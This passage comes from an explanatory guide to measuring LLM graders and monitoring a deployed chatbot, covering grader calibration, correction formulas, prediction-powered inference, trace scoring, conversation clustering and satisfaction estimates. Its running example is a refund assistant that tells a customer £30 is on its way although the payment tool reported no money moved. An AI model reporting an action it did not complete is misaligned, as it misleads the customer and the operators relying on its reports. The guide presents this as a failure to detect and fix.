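Yang and colleagues compared automated graders with people on two datasets where several people had labelled the same items. On the first, agreement (kappa) was 0.92 between people and 0.75 between the best grader and people, so the grader clearly had room to improve. On the second, the best grader's kappa was 0.62, higher than the 0.56 between people. When people disagree that much, their labels can't show whether a different grader would be more accurate.

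## Can a grader's errors be measured and corrected?

A team can measure a grader's errors by having people label a random sample of outputs and running the grader on the same sample, a step known as calibration. At the refund shop, the refunds manager and the grader scored the same 200 replies, which put the grader's sensitivity at 91% and its specificity at about 63%. The shop can use those two figures to estimate the true pass rate from the grader's pass rate. This corrects only the overall rate, so the shop still won't know which of the passed replies were bad.

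### Tuning a grader and testing it

Several vendors sell a feature for fitting a grader to human labels, usually called "alignment". LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* presents LangSmith's version, which LangChain says works for graders of both test sets and live traffic. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* describes a version in which the grader scores stored traces, people add their own ratings, and the software adjusts the grader to match. Databricks says this improves agreement with people by 30% to 50%.

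*Judge Alignment*, a guide to the open-source toolkit MLflow, describes a default method that adjusts the grader through its prompt. The method stores general rules drawn from people's explanations, along with particular examples, especially ones the grader got wrong. For each new output, MLflow gives the grader all the rules and the most relevant examples.

As with a tuned prompt, the shop needs a second labelled sample to test the tuned grader, because the grader's memory may already contain the manager's verdicts on the conversations used for tuning. The two samples can also have different shares of negative examples. Microsoft's *Align judges with humans* recommends at least 30% for tuning, while a random test sample from a good product will contain far fewer.

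The test should report both the outputs the grader wrongly passed and those it wrongly failed. Langfuse describes a calibration run that reports how often the grader and the human labels agree, but this figure can hide low specificity. Potato's *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, a guide to an open annotation tool, adds kappa and the table needed for the correction, which separates the two kinds of error.

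### The correction formula

A grader passes most of the good outputs and some of the bad ones, so on average

displayed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (displayed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose the shop had a grader with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, like the lenient ones in the Singapore study, and the dashboard showed a 90% pass rate. The true pass rate would be (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1), which is 0.15 / 0.21, or about 71%.

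With that grader, the expected displayed score ranges from 75% if every reply is bad to 96% if every reply is good. Correcting a score for this 21-point range means subtracting 75 points and dividing by 0.21, which magnifies sampling error nearly five times. A displayed 90% on 200 cases has a margin of error of about 4 points, but the corrected score of 71% has a margin of about 20 points, even if the shop knows the grader's error rates exactly.

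Real improvements also appear smaller by the same factor. If a new prompt raises the true pass rate from 71% to 81%, the displayed rate rises only from about 90% to 92%. With 200 cases, the shop can reliably detect a displayed gain of about 6 points, which here would require a true gain of nearly 29. No formula can recover the lost precision, so a team with a grader this lenient should improve or replace it first.

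### The margin of error after correction

The shop has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, give a confidence interval that includes it. Write p for the displayed pass rate on n outputs, θ for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of good and bad outputs in the labelled sample. The standard error is then roughly

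SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the labels. The full method also adds a few imaginary passes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples.

Suppose the shop's grader, with its 91% sensitivity and 63% specificity, scores 1,800 new conversations and passes 85% of them. Without correction, the shop would report a pass rate of 85%, plus or minus 1.6 points. Correcting for the grader's errors gives 89%, with an interval from about 81% to 99%. Scoring more conversations would barely narrow that interval, because almost nine tenths of the variance comes from the 200 labels.

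Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with 1,000 outputs, 200 labels, 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error happened to cancel. The researchers also used GPT-4.1-mini to grade answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of models' answers. The intervals contained the rate based on human votes in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 points wide on average. In another example in the paper, about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but the true pass rate there is zero, so the example is a poor guide for a product that mostly works.

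If the shop ignored the grader and the manager labelled 200 of the new conversations, the margin of error would be about 4.3 points, half that of the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected grader would do better than people alone with the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the grader can score unlimited outputs, both must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are good. By the same formula, both must reach about 93% when nine tenths are good. None of the seven graders the team tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

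### Prediction-powered inference

The shop doesn't have to choose between the manager's labels and the grader's scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine a small set of measurements with a large set of machine predictions. The resulting intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. For the shop, the basic version works like this:

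1. The grader scores 1,800 conversations and passes 85%.
2. The manager labels another 200, drawn at random from the same week, and passes 178 of them, or 89%.
3. The grader scores those 200 as well and passes 168, or 84%.
4. On the labelled conversations the grader's rate was 5 points too low, so the shop adds 5 points to the 85% and reports 90%.

If the grader and the manager disagreed on 26 of the 200, the margin of error is 5.2 points. That is worse than the 4.3 points from the manager's labels alone, because the basic version relies too heavily on a mediocre grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

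estimate = human pass rate + λ × (grader's pass rate on unlabelled outputs − its pass rate on labelled outputs)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. Any fixed weight gives the right answer on average, even if the grader is biased, and a suitable weight makes the estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone. Here the best weight is about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 89.4% with a margin of 3.9 points.

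The 1,800 machine scores therefore help only as much as about 46 extra human labels would. The gain depends on the grader. If the grader had 97% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 1,800 scores would make the manager's 200 labels as useful as about 500.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two kinds of data but also limits the grader's error rates to a range calculated from the human labels. Its method searches for the failure rate and the grader error rates within that range that together best fit the data. A team using this method therefore still needs a labelled sample.

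On tests with toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods. When the researchers also grouped outputs by the grader's confidence, the reduction reached about 30%. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by up to about 5% and 16%, respectively. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. But if the bounds on the grader's error rates exclude the real rates, the result is biased, and more data won't remove the bias unless the bounds are corrected. A small team would lose little by using the simpler weighted average.

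### When the error rates change

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same population as the outputs it describes. Suppose the shop reuses its old sample, in which the manager and the grader each passed 80%. Their pass rates don't differ, so the basic method leaves the grader's new pass rate of 85% unchanged. The correction formula gives 89% from the same labels because it uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which can stay the same while the share of good replies rises. Lee and colleagues present this as an advantage of the formula, and their simulations support it, but they held the error rates constant in those simulations.

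A new prompt for the assistant can also change the grader's error rates. Suppose it makes replies clearer but no more likely to be correct, and the grader now passes 95% of the good ones instead of 91%. If 90% of replies are good under both prompts, the displayed pass rate rises from 85% to 89%. Correcting both rates with the old calibration shows a rise from 90% to 97%, even though the share of good replies hasn't changed.

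Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology exam questions, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the comparison came out as follows:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
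| Formula, one calibration for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate calibrations | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered estimate, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. This happened because the grader could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the divisor in the correction formula, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. The prediction-powered estimate got the direction of the lead right but overstated its size threefold.

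Fiedler chose biology as a failure case, and two prompts on the same model will probably differ less than two different models. But the shared correction also failed in mathematics, where the check found no clear difference in the grader's accuracy. It put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were practically tied. The shop should therefore label some replies from each version before trusting a corrected difference between them.

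Error rates can also vary between kinds of request. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested a grader that met their overall standard on 485 pairs of answers. On the 154 pairs about following precise instructions, it chose the labelled answer in only 58 under the stricter of two grading prompts. A grader could be accurate on requests about cracked lamps but poor on those about old kettles, and its average error rates would then change with the mix of requests. Lee and colleagues suggest calculating the correction separately for each group and then averaging, which requires enough labels in each group.

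### When people change their standards

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose 180 of 200 replies are good, the grader makes no mistakes, and the manager marks 9 of the good replies as bad. The manager has then marked 29 replies as bad, and the grader fails only 20 of them. The grader would appear to have a specificity of 69%, and the correction would lower the pass rate from 90%, which is right, to 85.5%.

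People sometimes change their labels as they work out what they want. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria and checks automated graders against the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. The task was to extract names and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria in order to grade, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call "criteria drift".

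Some participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later decided that it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether an output could include "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Several went back to change earlier grades, while one gave some bad grades only to stay consistent with previous ones.

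The study was small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had supplied. A refunds manager with a written policy may change criteria less. But the policy doesn't cover everything, and halfway through the labelling the manager may decide that a correct refund with a vague payment date should fail. The first hundred labels then follow a different rubric from the second hundred. Sensitivity and specificity calculated from all 200 don't measure the grader's accuracy under either rubric, so the manager has to relabel the first hundred.

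### Cases with more than one defensible answer

Suppose the assistant ends a chat with "Your refund should arrive soon." One Yes-or-No question in the shop's rubric is whether the last message makes clear what happens next, and a reasonable person could give either answer. If the manager picks Yes and the grader picks No, this counts as an error in the calibration, although both might have accepted either answer.

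In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks. They compared the usual method, in which human raters must choose one answer, with one that lets them mark every answer they consider reasonable. Graders chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse at their intended job, such as filtering content. In an example about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for agreement with people's single answers, and Mistral Small ranked second from last. But Mistral Small's decisions to allow or block a comment matched people's decisions best.

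The size of this effect is uncertain. The datasets recorded only the answer each person chose, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often that person would also have accepted the other answer. Toxicity is also more open to interpretation than whether the shop owed someone £30.

The first recommendation is to write instructions that settle the doubtful cases. The shop could add that a message without a payment date fails, or add a third option, "Could be either", and say when to use it. Where that isn't possible, raters can mark all the reasonable answers. For a team that already has a large set of single-answer labels, collecting both a single answer and all the reasonable answers on about 100 items worked almost as well as having both for every item.

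### What a small team can do

Published advice on the number of labels varies widely. MLflow's sample code sets a minimum of 10 labelled traces, Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 examples, and Potato describes 100 to 200 as the standard. The smaller numbers may be enough to improve a grader's prompt but are too small to measure its specificity. If 90% of the shop's replies are good, a random sample of 50 will include about five bad ones. A grader that catches three of the five could have a true specificity from about 23% to 88%. Even 200 random replies will contain only about 20 bad ones, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

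A sensible plan for the shop is to read about 20 conversations before finalizing the rubric, as one EvalGen user suggested. It can then tune the grader on 50 conversations that include many known failures, and test it on 200 random ones. Labeling those 200 at two minutes each would take the manager a little under seven hours. A colleague should label 50 of them without seeing the manager's answers, to find where the rubric is unclear. If the shop needs a better estimate of specificity, it can label more bad replies, but it has to keep them out of the prediction-powered estimate, which depends on a random sample.

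How often to repeat this depends on what has changed. Usami and colleagues consider a grader new whenever its model, prompt template, rubric or the code that parses its verdict changes. If only the model or prompt changes, the shop can run the new grader on the replies it has already labelled, with no further human labelling. A new rubric may require new labels for the same replies. When the assistant itself changes, the shop needs labels on replies from the new version. Between changes, labelling 50 random replies a month would reveal a shift in the pass rate of about 9 points or more, but not a smaller shift or a rare failure.

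A person should check the cases that the grader marks "Unknown", those on which two graders disagree, and those where a mistake would be expensive, such as a refund above a set amount. The manager should also read a few random conversations that the grader passed. If the manager and a colleague still disagree after checking the policy, the policy's owner should decide, and the decision should go into the rubric. The shop should keep cases it picked for being doubtful or expensive out of the calibration sample, because they are harder than ordinary conversations and would make the grader look worse than it is.

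## What does monitoring record and score after launch?

Software must record a live conversation before a grader can score it. LangSmith records each step the product takes, such as a model call or a tool call, as a timed entry called a run (other monitoring tools call it a span). All the runs triggered by one customer message form a trace. The traces from one conversation form a thread if the product's code gives them a shared ID, according to LangChain.

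On a busy afternoon, a customer tells the refund assistant that the £30 lamp in order 4471 arrived cracked. The first message might produce this trace:

| Run | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | 1.4 s | 0.3p | Asks to look up order 4471 |
| Order lookup | 0.2 s | – | £30 lamp, delivered four days ago |
| Model call | 1.6 s | 0.3p | Asks to refund £30 |
| Payment tool | 0.3 s | – | "Busy, no money has moved, try again" |
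| Model call | 1.5 s | 0.4p | Tells the customer that £30 is on its way |

The customer writes "Thanks!", which produces a second trace with a single model call, and the conversation ends.

### What software can count

Monitoring software can use these entries to count requests, tokens, errors and failed tool calls, and to measure how long requests take. It calculates the cost from the token count and the model's price. LangSmith reports the median response time and the 99th percentile, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. The 99th percentile can show that a few customers waited a minute when most waited five seconds.

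Even these counts depend on how a developer wrote the product. LangSmith counts a run as an error if it has an error status. If the payment tool returns its "busy" message as ordinary text, the run ends normally and the dashboard shows no tool failures. The developer has to make the tool report an error whenever a payment doesn't go through.

None of these counts shows whether the refund was right. For most live conversations, a model grader has to judge that.

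### How live scoring works

LangSmith can score each trace separately or score a whole conversation once it ends. LangChain describes the second method in five steps:

1. LangSmith stores each new trace under the conversation's ID.
2. It waits until no trace has arrived for a set time, which is 10 minutes by default and at least 2, and then treats the conversation as complete.
3. It joins the messages into one transcript, removing the repeats that arise when a product resends the earlier messages with each new one.
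4. It sends the transcript to the grader with the team's grading prompt.
5. It stores the score with the conversation, under a name the team has chosen.

The waiting time is a guess about how customers behave. If someone spends 15 minutes looking for an order number, LangSmith may send the grader an incomplete conversation. A longer wait would avoid this but delay every score. LangSmith also scores only traces from the past seven days, so if the lamp's owner returns to the same chat after ten days to ask about the money, the grader won't receive the original promise.

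The team also chooses what goes into the transcript. It can send all the messages, only those between the customer and the assistant, or just the first question and the last answer. These three options leave out tool calls made within a trace, unless the product repeats them in its own input or output. The "trajectory" option includes the tool calls and their results. The shop should choose it, even though longer transcripts cost more to grade, because a grader is unlikely to catch the false promise without seeing the tool calls and results.

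### Grading without a reference answer

Dynatrace's free scoring tool, dt-evals, has 15 built-in measures, most of which need only the conversation and the material the assistant was working from. A grader can judge whether a reply answers the question, whether the supplied documents support it, whether it exposes personal data or contains abuse, and whether the customer shows signs of frustration. The measure for factual accuracy, however, compares the reply with an expected or known-correct answer, which test cases include but the shop rarely has for a live conversation.

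The shop's grader can therefore check a reply against the refund policy and the order record, but it can't check whether the policy or the record is correct. If the prompt still contains last year's return period, a reply that repeats it will pass. A reply that repeats a wrong delivery date from the courier's data will also pass.

### Choosing which conversations to score

Scoring costs money each time a grader runs. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, suggests scoring every trace during development and a small sample once the product has many users. LangChain's *Pricing* lists $0.015 for each run of a ready-made grader called Perceived Error. If the shop has 20,000 conversations a month, it would pay $15 to score a random 5% and $300 to score them all, so it has little reason to score only 5%. With two million conversations, scoring them all would cost $30,000, and a sample makes more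 sense.

A team can also filter conversations before sampling them. LangChain's examples of filters include bad user feedback, a call to a particular tool, and a low score from another grader. Filtering by another grader's score lets a team use a cheap grader on everything and a better one on the doubtful cases.

Filtering makes the overall pass rate harder to calculate. Suppose the assistant calls the payment tool in 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations, and the shop scores all of those plus 5% of the other 14,000. If 90% of the payment conversations pass and 96% of the others do, the pass rate is 90.6% among scored conversations but 94.2% among all conversations. The scored rate is lower because payment conversations, which pass less often, are overrepresented in the sample. To get the overall rate, the shop has to weight each group's pass rate by that group's share of all conversations.

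LangSmith lets a team limit its weekly spending on a grader. When spending reaches the limit, it pauses the grader until Monday at midnight UTC or someone raises the limit. If a sale doubles the shop's traffic, scoring could stop on Thursday and leave the year's busiest weekend unscored.

### Finding problems that nobody listed

Several tools look for problems that no rubric covers by summarising conversations, grouping similar summaries, naming each group and counting its members. LangSmith's version launched as the Insights Agent. LangChain's *Improve agent quality with Insights Agent and Multi-turn Evals, now in LangSmith* (2025) describes two main ways the tool could then group conversations, by what users wanted or by what had gone wrong.

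The team gives the product, now called Insights, a question such as "What do users ask for most?" According to LangChain, one model summarises up to 500 traces from the past week, and another sorts the summaries into categories and subcategories. Insights then samples new conversations, aiming for about 1,000 a week by default, and assigns each to the category that fits best. The shop might find a category called "Customers asking about refunds that haven't arrived", although nobody had written a test for it.

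The counts cover only the sampled conversations. If Insights analyses a fifth of the shop's traffic and puts 40 conversations in that category, the total across all traffic is probably around 200. Insights also keeps its categories until someone refreshes them, and it assigns every conversation to one even when none fits well. A new kind of failure can therefore go unnoticed in an old category, so the shop should refresh the categories after each change to the prompt. Datadog's Patterns feature instead puts conversations that fit no group into a separate group of outliers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, groups failed conversations by type and then by root cause.

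*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's own system for grouping conversations and reports tests of its accuracy. A small model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. A second program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the summaries into a chosen number of groups by repeatedly assigning each summary to the nearest centre point and moving each centre point to the average position of its members. A larger model names the groups and arranges them under broader headings. The researchers estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it for the summaries.

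The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. But the researchers gave Clio the topic names in both tests, so these figures measure how well it sorts conversations into known categories, not how well it discovers new ones. When Clio created the broad headings itself, the researchers judged the results only by inspection. Most looked sensible, though Clio put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that included technology troubleshooting.

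People also checked Clio's work on real conversations and rated 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some topics out. In a check of 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups, about 3% of the conversations in each group didn't clearly belong there.

These results are good, but the artificial topics were as different as financial planning and theology. Nearly all of the shop's conversations are about refunds. It is harder to separate refunds the shop never sent from refunds that haven't yet reached the customer's bank, because customers describe both in the same words.

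Grouping conversations can also reveal patterns that a grader can't find by checking them one at a time. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. If fifty new customers reported the same cracked lamp in nearly the same words, the shop's grader might correctly pass each refund and still miss the pattern.

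Clio can't find rare behaviour, because it looks for patterns across many conversations and, outside safety investigations, discards small groups to protect privacy. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) nevertheless conclude in *CLIOPATRA* that Clio's layers of protection are not enough to keep users' data private. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers in August 2026.

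### Alerts

An alert sends a message when a measurement crosses a limit. LangChain's example is an alert that goes off when more than 5% of runs in the past five minutes end in an error. LangSmith can also set alerts on cost, response time and the number of runs. If the shop's chat window breaks, no requests arrive and the error count stays at zero, but an alert for too few runs would still go off.

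A team can also set alerts on the average score from users or graders, as LangChain notes. These alerts work less well over short periods. Dynatrace suggests an alert when more than 10% of the checks for unsupported statements fail within 15 minutes. The shop's 20,000 conversations a month average about seven every 15 minutes, so a single failure would trigger the alert. The grader that the shop compared with its refunds manager wrongly failed about 9% of good replies. At that error rate, the alert would go off in about half of all 15-minute periods even if the assistant made no mistakes.

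LangSmith's alerts cover only 5 or 15 minutes of data. For judged scores, a shop this small would do better to compare pass rates by day or week, and keep alerts for errors, costs and traffic. It should also check that its alerts arrive, because LangSmith can report that a test alert to another company's system succeeded even if that system rejected it.

### From a failed conversation to a test case

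If the grader marks the lamp conversation as a failure, someone at the shop opens the trace and finds the "busy" message. They check the payment records, confirm that the customer is still owed £30, and pay it. They can then turn the conversation into a test case. LangSmith lets a team add traces directly from a group to a test set, or put them in a queue for a person to review first.

To reproduce this case, the test needs a copy of the customer's message and a test payment service that returns the "busy" message. Otherwise, the refund will go through and the assistant will pass without facing the problem. The expected result also has to change. The assistant should try the payment again and, if that fails, tell the customer that the money hasn't been sent.

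LangChain sells a service called Engine that does much of this work automatically. It runs every six hours, groups failures, looks for their causes, and suggests fixes and new tests. A run typically costs $7 to $45, or about $840 to $5,400 over 30 days. For the refund shop, that is several times the cost of scoring every conversation. A person would still have to check each expected answer against the refund policy.

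### Scoring an answer or blocking it

LangSmith scores the lamp conversation after the customer has read the false promise. Scoring each trace separately would produce a result sooner, but still after the assistant had sent the reply. Scoring from traces can therefore only help the shop correct the mistake and protect later customers. LaunchDarkly's *A practical guide for LLM observability, AI evaluation, and real-time quality monitoring* compares recording to a security camera and live scoring to a security guard, but a guard, unlike scoring from traces, can stop someone at the door.

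To block a bad answer, the shop has to put a check between the assistant and the customer, who then waits for it to finish. Errors also do more harm here, because wrongly blocking a good reply leaves a customer without an answer about their refund, while wrongly failing one after it is sent only takes a minute of a staff member's time to review. A code check is better where possible. For example, the shop's software could hold back any message that promises a refund unless the payment service has confirmed the refund.

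Anthropic also separates the two jobs. It uses separate classifiers to detect and block harmful conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's groups as leads for people to investigate. At the time of their paper, Anthropic took no automatic action against users based on Clio's groups alone.

### What is missing from the record

Software removes some information before it reaches the record. LangChain's gateway, a program that passes messages between a product and its model provider, can remove personal data and passwords. If the shop's software replaces every address with "ADDRESS", a grader can't tell whether the assistant repeated the customer's own address or revealed someone else's. The shop could instead use a consistent code for each customer, which would preserve that difference without storing the address.

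Some customers also forbid storage. Tamkin and colleagues excluded all business customers from their published results. Anthropic's safety investigations covered more of its traffic but still left out certain organisations whose contracts don't let Anthropic keep their data. A pass rate calculated from stored conversations describes only the customers who allow storage, and the others may use the product differently.

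Vendors also delete most traces after a fixed period. The table compares the standard periods for live conversations in LangChain's price list, Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* and Langfuse's *Data Retention*.

| Service | Shortest standard period | Longest standard period |
|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | 14 days | 180 days |
| Datadog | 15 days | 90 days |
| Langfuse's hosted service | 30 days | 3 years |

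How long records are kept depends on the plan or, in LangSmith, on what the team pays to keep. Langfuse customers can choose a shorter period, down to three days, while teams that run the software on their own machines keep everything unless they set a limit. If a customer complains after three weeks that the £30 never arrived, a team using LangSmith's shorter period will find that the conversation has already been deleted.

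Retention rules also affect which conversations the shop can review later. LangChain says that LangSmith, by default, keeps a trace for the longer period if a live grader has scored it. If the shop scores only conversations with a thumbs-down, its older records will be mostly complaints, and a pass rate based on them will be too low. LangChain describes a rule that keeps a random 10% of all traces for longer, which would give the shop a fairer sample. LangSmith keeps its graphs longer than the conversations behind them, so the shop might see that response times doubled in October but have no traces left to investigate.

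LangSmith keeps test cases indefinitely, which can be a problem when a customer asks the shop to erase their data. The shop can delete all traces marked with that customer's ID, provided it attached the ID when recording them, but this doesn't delete test cases copied from those traces. According to LangChain, an ordinary deletion removes a test case only from the current version of the test set, so the shop needs a "hard delete" to erase it from older versions as well. The shop can avoid most of this work by replacing the customer's details with invented ones when it creates the test case.

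## How is satisfaction inferred from a conversation?

The most direct way to find out whether users were satisfied is to ask them, with a thumbs-up button or a short survey. The ratings they choose to give are called explicit feedback, but few users give any. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that 372 professional developers at Google rated about 200 (0.6%) of their roughly 36,000 exchanges with the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) reports that customers of an online fundraising platform rated 5.55% of 70,450 support conversations.

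At rates like these, the refund shop's 20,000 conversations a month would still bring in several hundred ratings, enough for a narrow margin of error. But people with strong feelings are more likely to rate, which skews the results. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers are dissatisfied, and 4% of them leave a rating, compared with 2% of everyone else. The ratings will then show 18% dissatisfied. The shop could ask for ratings more insistently, but *Large scale hybrid approach for predicting user satisfaction with conversational agents*, a paper on Amazon's Alexa assistant, warns that too many requests can hurt the user's experience. Its method combines the ratings users give with predictions from two models, one trained on users' ratings and the other on annotators' labels.

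Many monitoring tools assign a satisfaction label without asking anyone. They usually infer satisfaction from implicit feedback, behaviour that the software treats as a sign of how satisfied the user is, such as thanking, rephrasing or swearing. Researchers have checked these labels against users' own ratings, other people's opinions of the same transcript, or what users did later. A label can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

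### Grading the whole conversation

A model grader can label a customer satisfied or dissatisfied from the full transcript. *Conversation Quality*, a page from the monitoring-software vendor Galileo, describes a ready-made grader that labels each conversation GOOD or BAD based on its tone and the user's engagement. The label covers how the conversation flowed, not whether the user's task succeeded. If the assistant cheerfully promises £30 but never sends it, and the customer replies "Thanks!", the correct label under this definition is GOOD.

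The grader is supposed to count only frustration aimed at the bot. Galileo says one common cause of low scores is that the grader mistakenly counts frustration with something else. A refund assistant will encounter a lot of this frustration, since many customers arrive already angry with the courier.

In Galileo's own test against expert labels, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 92.5% of the good conversations and 82.7% of the bad ones, and 91% of its BAD labels were right. Those figures imply that about half of the test conversations were bad. If only 10% of the shop's conversations are bad, about 55% of the same grader's BAD labels will be right, because there are many more good conversations to mislabel. The experts were judging other people's conversations, so the test doesn't show whether the users would have agreed with the labels.

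Potteiger compared labels with customers' own ratings. GPT-5.4 read the text of each support conversation and estimated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. A separate prompt was used to label the customer's tone as positive, neutral or negative, which is what most "sentiment" dashboards show. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations, and 355 of those ratings were low (1 to 3).

| | Satisfaction estimate | Tone label |
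|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the customer's rating | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Share of low ratings it flagged (sensitivity) | 31% | 30% |
| Share of other ratings it left alone (specificity) | 97% | 93% |
| Share of its flags that were right | 51% | 29% |

The satisfaction estimate flagged about 216 conversations and was right about 110 of them. It missed the other 245 unhappy customers. The tone label found nearly as many unhappy customers but flagged about 367 conversations. Potteiger, who works for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the labels, concludes that a sentiment label is the wrong tool for customer support. The satisfaction estimate's advantage in false alarms looks real, but some of the gap in correlation may come from giving one measure five levels and the other three.

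The paper also emphasizes that the two measures disagree in 44% of conversations. About four fifths of those disagreements pair a neutral tone with high estimated satisfaction. These results don't contradict each other, because a customer who types an order number, gets a refund and leaves can be both neutral in tone and satisfied.

Overestimates of satisfaction are more worrying for the shop. GPT-5.4 estimated satisfaction at 4 for two customers who had stayed polite but rated their conversations 1. One had written a few messages about a refund that wouldn't go through, and commented that the process was "too convoluted". The other had been charged twice for a donation and denied a refund.

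Extreme estimates were much more reliable than those in the middle. When GPT-5.4 estimated a 1, about 86% of customers gave a low rating, compared with about 3% when it estimated a 5 and 35% to 47% when it estimated a 3. Potteiger also had the model record whether the customer reported a specific problem. In 62% of all conversations, the customer had reported a problem but seemed satisfied. A satisfaction score alone would miss those problems, so it would help the shop to ask both questions.

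### Learning the rubric from thumbs ratings

A general instruction such as "decide whether the user was satisfied" leaves the grader to guess how a particular product's users express themselves. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, describe a method called SPUR that works out the criteria from conversations that users have already rated. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, used GPT-4 in three steps:

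1. For each conversation with a thumbs-up, GPT-4 lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction. It does the same for dissatisfaction in conversations with a thumbs-down.
2. GPT-4 condenses these lists into two rubrics, one for each. There are too many reasons for a single prompt, so it works through them in batches and carries the current rubric forward into the next batch.
3. The model scores new, unrated conversations against the finished rubrics.

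For the refund shop, the second step might produce lines such as "asks again when the money will arrive" or "says they'll phone instead". The shop can see which lines a conversation matched, so someone can check the reason for a low score.

Lin and colleagues report that SPUR was more accurate than existing methods when few rated conversations were available, and that it learned different rubrics for different products. They also transferred individual rubric lines to a cheaper model based on embeddings, so a team doesn't need a large model for every conversation.

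However, SPUR's rubric depends on which customers leave ratings. If annoyed customers click thumbs-down and mildly disappointed ones close the window, the rubric will describe annoyance rather than mild disappointment. A shop could reduce this problem by asking a random sample of customers for a rating, although many will still ignore the request.

### The sentiment of the next message

Users often evaluate the assistant's previous reply in the same message as their next request. Nam and colleagues therefore had Gemini 1.5 Flash rate each message the Google developers sent after their first, on a five-level scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and assigned the rating to the assistant's previous reply.

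At first, the model often labelled pasted error messages negative even when the developer hadn't complained. The researchers added a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the error log, then repeated the analysis on the developer's words alone. The shop would need a similar step for customers who paste in a courier's apology.

About 7% of all messages were labeled negative and 1% positive. Together these labels gave a signal for 8% of exchanges, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings. The remaining messages were neutral or were opening messages, which have no earlier reply to react to. A third of the conversations had only one user message and so got no label.

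One of the researchers' checks on the sentiment labels compared them with thumbs ratings. For most of the roughly 200 replies that developers rated, the software found no positive or negative sentiment in the next message. In the 32 cases where it did, the two measures were clearly related. The published test statistic corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

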